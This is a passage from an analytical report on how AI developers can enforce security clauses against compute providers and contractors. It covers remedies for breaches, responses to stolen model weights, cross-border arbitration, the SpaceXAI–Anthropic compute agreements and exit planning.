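| Notice and time to repair | The provider broke a term | Often 30 days | Nobody can undo the harm |
| Service credit | The event that the clause names | Until the next bill | The deadline for claiming has passed |
| Suspending use of the site | Usually nothing, if the developer keeps paying | Hours | An intruder already has the data |
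| Damages from a court | A contract, the developer's own performance, a breach and a loss | Two to four years | The time limit has expired, or the provider has no money |
| Urgent court order | A strong case, and harm that money can't repair | Days to weeks | The thief is unknown or has published the files |
| Arbitration | The same as for damages | About two years | The same as for damages |
| Taking over operations | An event that the contract lists | Days to weeks, if replacement staff are ready | The provider has filed for bankruptcy |
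| Termination | A material breach that the provider didn't repair in time | The repair period, plus the move | The developer knew of the breach and carried on as normal |
| Return or deletion of data | Usually only that the contract has ended | Up to 210 days on CoreWeave's standard terms | Somebody has made another copy |

The developer doesn't yet know whether the technician came back that weekend. It can move unreleased models off the site and replace passwords and keys the same day, without proving anything. It should also demand in writing that the provider keep the door logs and camera footage. The sample terms let the provider erase footage after 90 days, so it could delete that weekend's recordings in early August.

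A formal notice starts the repair period. It has to identify the broken term and go to the address in the contract, or the provider can argue that the period never began. The notice should also ask for an investigation, because a repair such as cancelling an access badge doesn't establish who entered the data hall. It should state that the developer keeps all its rights. Under New York law, a customer that knows about a serious breach and continues as before may lose the right to end the contract over it, though it can still claim damages.

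The late removal earns the developer a credit of 1% of the month's fees, about $833,000, even if nobody used the badge. Some contracts make credits the customer's only remedy, so a security clause should state that credits don't replace other claims.

Withholding rent puts more pressure on the provider, but if a court later decides that the breach was too small to justify it, the developer has broken the contract itself. Leaving the machines idle while paying for them is safer but costs about $2.7 million a day.

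The developer has to show a loss to recover damages, so a claim may bring in nothing if nobody used the badge. Even if there was a loss, the liability cap may limit the claim. New York also gives customers only six years to bring most contract claims, normally counted from the breach rather than from the day the customer discovers it. A developer that learns in 2033 about a theft in 2026 may therefore have no contract claim left.

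Taking over operations means putting the developer's own staff, or a replacement firm, in charge of the site. The contract, the landlord's lease and the lenders' documents all have to allow this. A takeover suits a bare-metal site, where the developer already runs the software and needs only guards and technicians. It is hardly possible with a managed cloud service, because the cloud company's tools run everything. The developer also has to act before a struggling provider goes bankrupt, because a US bankruptcy filing automatically stops other companies from taking control of the provider's property, and usually from ending its contracts, unless the judge agrees.

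A developer that terminates over a breach risks a judge ruling that the breach was minor. Anthropic's deal with Amazon shows how much this could cost. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036, pay any shortfall, and stay unless Amazon commits a material breach. If Anthropic had spent $30 billion and left over repeated late badge removals, and a court decided that these weren't a material breach, it could owe up to $80 billion for machines it no longer used. The sample clause reduces this risk by stating that three late removals in six months are a material breach.

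A developer can ensure that some of its data is deleted without relying on the provider. If it encrypted the disks and holds the only key, destroying the key makes every file on them unreadable within seconds, including files on disks that the provider has lost. This doesn't help with weights that somebody copied from a running machine's memory.

### When somebody has taken the weights

A court judgment cannot recall stolen weights. A judge can order a person to delete the file and punish disobedience, but only if the court knows who has it and can reach them. In the badge example, the developer found out 27 days after the first night an intruder could have entered. A thief would need only 18.5 days to copy the weights out, even with a 10-megabit limit on outgoing data.

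A developer needs to act fastest just after a theft. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within a day. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get one, the developer has to show that it will probably win its case, that money couldn't repair the harm, and that the order would be fair to the other side and the public. It may also have to deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves mistaken.

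Developers can also sue under trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. They don't need a contract with the defendant, so they can sue a subcontractor's technician, or a rival that knowingly bought the stolen files. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can double the damages for a deliberate and malicious theft, and in extreme cases have the files seized before the thief knows about the lawsuit. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it.

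A trade-secret claim is much less useful against a provider that was merely careless, because poor security isn't theft. The developer's own carelessness can also defeat the claim, since it has to prove that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret. If it accepted weak security terms to get chips sooner, the defendant may quote those terms as evidence that it didn't. Publication is even worse for the developer, because weights that anyone can download are no longer secret. The developer can still sue the thief, but it has little hope of succeeding against the thousands of other people who may have downloaded the weights.

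The people who end up in court are usually employees who changed jobs, as in two lawsuits from 2025. xAI, which makes Grok, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files, and within days a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI for competitors. Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired, alleging that the employee had taken customer documents. A developer that sued a compute provider for neglecting security would have to argue different questions, such as what the contract meant by industry practice.

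Public records are a poor guide to how often developers enforce security terms against contractors. Arbitration is usually private, and a developer that depends on a provider has strong reasons to settle quietly rather than publicize a security failure. It may also take its business elsewhere, as Meta did with Mercor and Sama. A shortage of published rulings therefore wouldn't show that contractors comply or that the clauses fail. It would make it harder for lawyers to predict how a judge would read the clauses, which gives both sides more reason to settle.

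Trade-secret suits can also take years. In 2008 the Chinese radio maker Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential documents with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and a US jury awarded it about $765 million in 2020. An appeals court agreed in 2024 that US law could apply to Hytera's sales in other countries, because Hytera had promoted the radios at US trade shows, but it ordered part of the award reduced. Radio designs can stay valuable for that long, but a stolen AI model may be obsolete within two years, so any order a developer won against its use would probably come too late to matter.

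### Enforcing a contract abroad

A contract with a foreign provider should settle which law applies, whether a court or private arbitrators will decide disputes, and where they will sit. These choices are separate, so a developer could rent machines in Malaysia under New York law and agree to arbitrate in Singapore, whose courts would supervise the arbitration.

Arbitration is popular in such deals mainly because the winner can collect abroad. No general treaty makes other countries enforce an American court's judgment, so a party that wins in court may have to start again under local rules. The New York Convention of 1958 requires its members to enforce foreign arbitration awards, and more than 170 countries have joined, including China, India, Kenya, Malaysia and the UAE. The winner takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in the country where the loser has assets. That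 court can refuse only for a few reasons, such as that the loser had no fair chance to present its case, the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or enforcement would offend the country's public policy. It can't refuse just because it thinks the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong.

The public policy exception gives a hostile court some room to refuse enforcement, and the court may favour a contractor with close links to its government. The Convention also helps only with assets in countries that have joined it. Some contractors have bank accounts or customers abroad, and the developer should find out where before it signs.

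Arbitration works badly in an emergency. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator has 15 days after receiving the file to make an order. The provider learns of the request, which gives a dishonest manager time to move a disk. The order also binds only the companies that agreed to arbitrate, so it can't stop a technician who has left with a copy. Singapore's courts will enforce emergency orders, but in many countries it is uncertain whether courts will, because the drafters of the Convention had final awards in mind.

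The contract should therefore let the developer ask any competent court for urgent help without giving up arbitration. In the Malaysian example, the developer would need a local judge, because an order from New York doesn't entitle anyone to enter a building near Kuala Lumpur. To avoid spending the first week after a theft finding a lawyer, the developer can choose a local law firm in advance, give it a signed authority to act, and prepare a draft application with blanks for the date and the machines.

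### When the contractor has nothing to pay with

Suppose the developer wins $200 million from a foreign data-centre company that has $15 million in the bank, rents its building and uses chips owned by a lender. The developer will recover at most $15 million, and less if other creditors share it.

Before it signs, the developer has to deal with the risk that the contractor can't pay. It can ask a richer parent company to guarantee the contractor's debts, or ask for a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when the developer presents the documents listed in the letter. The bank doesn't investigate the breach, so the developer can receive the money within days, before the two sides argue about it. Insurance may also help, but insurers often exclude war and state-sponsored attacks, and theft by someone working for a government is one of the most important threats.

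The simplest protection is to pay in arrears. If the developer in the example pays 60 days in arrears, it always owes the provider about $167 million, from which it can usually deduct a proven loss. A developer that pays in advance is instead lending the provider money. Compute providers with a queue of customers can insist on advance payment. Labelling firms are more likely to accept arrears, though small ones may need the cash sooner to pay their workers.

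### The SpaceXAI agreements

Anthropic can leave one large supplier without proving a breach. It rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the rival model Grok. The two sides described the terms differently during 2026. The wording in the table comes from SpaceX's first prospectus, as quoted by Willison; a post by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026); SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026); and Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

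| Date in 2026 | Who described it | Payment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk | None given | A 180-day lease, then 90 days' notice by either side |
| June | SpaceX, amended | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Three months, then 90 days' notice by either side |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion in total; about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers everything, expected in December | Locked in until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, then 90 days' notice by either side |

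Musk's version, read literally, bound both companies for about nine months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reconciles it with the amended prospectus by counting the notice period as part of the 180 days, since three months plus 90 days is about six months. Neither a post nor a press report is a reliable source for a developer's exit date. Anthropic's October description is the best public guide because it covers the later amendments.

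Anthropic gave only the months in which the lock-ins end. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could end in late April and late June 2027 if either side gave notice at the end of each lock-in. If the lock-ins expire at the start of the month, the dates would be early April and the end of May. From December to the end of June, Anthropic would pay at most seven months' fees, or $21.7 billion. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and most of it is due only if neither company ends the agreements early.

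Giving three months' notice on both agreements costs about $9.3 billion, at $3.1 billion a month. That is more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts at $16.96 billion. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that either side could use the notice right "without adverse contractual consequences", so there is no further penalty.

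How much of the $9.3 billion Anthropic would waste depends on why it was leaving. If it had found a cheaper supplier, it could use the machines until the last day and waste almost nothing. If it thought an intruder was inside the site, it would want to remove its models immediately and would pay the full sum for idle chips. A breach before the lock-ins end would cost more. If Anthropic had lost confidence in the site at the start of December 2026, it would have owed between about $12 billion and $22 billion, depending on how the fees are divided between the agreements and when each lock-in ends, unless the agreements let it leave sooner for a breach.

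### When a threat to leave is credible

SpaceX depends heavily on one customer, which supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. The analyst Kutgun Maral calculated that Anthropic's payments would make up 25–28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue for the first quarter of 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* (2026). At $3.1 billion a month, each day that the machines stood empty would cost SpaceX about $103 million, so it should prefer spending $100 million on better locks and guards to losing even one day of payments.

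But SpaceX may not expect the capacity to sit idle. It told the Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing power was scarce, or that it could use the chips for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, since it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic, but market conditions support its claim. Its finance chief said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The 90 days' notice would also give SpaceX time to find another customer.

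Anthropic couldn't build a replacement site in 90 days. SpaceX says it brought the first part of its Colossus II site online in 91 days, its fastest time, and that a new 100-megawatt data centre typically takes about two years. Anthropic would therefore need to arrange replacement capacity long before giving notice. Some is on its way, with the first gigawatt of AMD chips due in the first half of 2027 and TeraWulf adding about 401 megawatts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The AMD chips may arrive just as the SpaceXAI agreements become cancellable, but any delay would weaken Anthropic's position in the months when it mattered most.

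The price of the replacement matters too. Suppose a fault at the site raises the yearly chance of a $4 billion theft by ten percentage points, an expected loss to Anthropic of $400 million a year. A year's rent is $37.2 billion, so moving everything is worth the money only if the new supplier charges at most about 1% more. SpaceX can work this out too, so a threat to leave over security alone is weak unless the fault is severe or the alternative is about as cheap. Harm to the public from a stolen model would justify a higher price, but SpaceX may doubt that Anthropic would pay it.

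Two approaches are more believable. Anthropic can move only its unreleased models to another supplier and use SpaceXAI's machines for work that a thief would value less. SpaceX has reason to believe Anthropic would do this because Anthropic would lose little. Anthropic can also bring up security when it negotiates the next price or expansion, because SpaceX then has a large order to win and better guards would cost very little in comparison.

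### How SpaceX could use the same clause

SpaceX can also give notice, and the short term was meant to allow this. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for it and might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX told investors in its amended prospectus that the structure lets it move capacity to its own projects.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX* (2026) describes a scenario from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya in which computing power becomes scarcer, SpaceX gives 90 days' notice and then asks two or three times the price, or $6.2–9.3 billion a month. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) reports that Musk said in June the deal might be renewed "at a lower price, the same price, a higher price", or might end.

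The clause therefore makes it risky for Anthropic to complain about security. If Anthropic demanded an inspection that SpaceX disliked, SpaceX could refuse and give notice without explanation. Anthropic would have three months to replace hundreds of thousands of chips, while SpaceX would have other customers waiting and its own model to train. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that cloud providers may favour their own competing products, including when allocating computing capacity. A provider that did so could wait for the notice period to end without breaking any term.

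Musk promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide "a reasonable off-ramp". That may be sincere, but Anthropic couldn't safely plan around a social media post. It would do better to negotiate different notice periods for the two sides, for example a year for SpaceX and 90 days for itself, or less after a serious security failure. SpaceX would probably charge for this, because it would be giving up the flexibility it asked for. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have ended the deal by about early November 2026. In October, Anthropic got a longer lock-in, which protects it from an early termination but also delays its own exit.

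By late November neither company was known to have given notice, and their intentions were unclear. On 11 November an X account posted a summary of an alleged meeting at which Anthropic told analysts that the deal wouldn't last beyond mid-2027, but Infobae reports that neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the machines back but expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic was "extremely likely" to go on renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), which notes that this isn't a confirmed order. Both companies were months from their first chance to give notice, so each had an interest in appearing unconcerned about losing the other.

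A developer could ask its provider for a fixed payment after a serious security failure, which would save it from having to prove lost profits. As with a fee credit, the sum would have to be a plausible estimate of the loss. The published deals between SpaceX and the coding company Cursor offer one model. In April 2026 they signed two agreements, one for SpaceX to supply computing power and one giving it the option to buy Cursor. If SpaceX had committed a material breach of the option agreement and failed to fix it, Cursor could have left with a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion in deferred fees. These payments were not tied to security, and SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor.

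### What an exit plan needs

A developer needs an exit plan for each major contractor in case either side ends the contract. The plan should begin with spare capacity. Keeping a full duplicate of a site such as Colossus would double the bill, so the developer has to decide which work moves first. Customer service usually moves before training, because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy. Reserving spare capacity equal to a tenth of what the developer rents from SpaceXAI would cost about $3.7 billion a year at the same price. A cheaper alternative is an option to take extra machines from an existing supplier at a fixed price, if any supplier will sell one during a shortage.

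The developer also needs **portable software**. Code tuned for one provider's chips and network may run slowly or not at all elsewhere. Moving between two providers of Nvidia chips is easier than moving from Nvidia chips to Google's or AMD's. Anthropic's software for spreading work over several kinds of chip helps, but the only convincing test of portability is to run real work at the replacement site, perhaps for a day each month. The test should include the security controls, so that nobody has to rebuild the key server and staff lists in a hurry.

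Data can take longer to move than models. A two-terabyte model fits on a single disk, but SpaceX describes the storage at its sites as exabyte-scale (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Sending one exabyte at one terabit per second takes about 93 days, longer than the 90-day notice period. A developer with that much data at one site should keep a second copy elsewhere of whatever it couldn't recreate, and record which files it can abandon.

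The contractor has to provide **proof of deletion**, and the developer should start preparing for it when the first machine arrives. The developer can record every disk's serial number at installation and check that list against the certificates of destruction when the contract ends. It can also send a witness and have an independent laboratory try to recover data from a random sample of the wiped disks. It needs a signed statement from a senior manager at the contractor as well, since a false one would strengthen a later claim. If a financing company owns the machines, it has to agree to all of this in advance, or it may remove them before anybody has wiped them.

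None of this rules out another copy, so the contract should let the developer inspect records for at least a year after it leaves, as OpenAI's terms for professional services firms do. The developer should read logs from the contract's last few weeks most closely, because staff who know it is ending may be less afraid of being caught.

An exit plan for a labelling firm is smaller but also has to cover the workers. The developer should remove the firm's accounts on the last day, collect or delete the project chats, and keep paying for counselling. It may want to move experienced workers to the new firm, so its contract with the old firm should not let that firm stop them from leaving.

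The plan should also name the person who can order a move at any hour. In the badge example, an engineer who saw strange traffic on a Saturday night would need authority to shut down a training run that might have cost many millions of dollars, without waiting for a lawyer to decide whether the provider had broken the contract.
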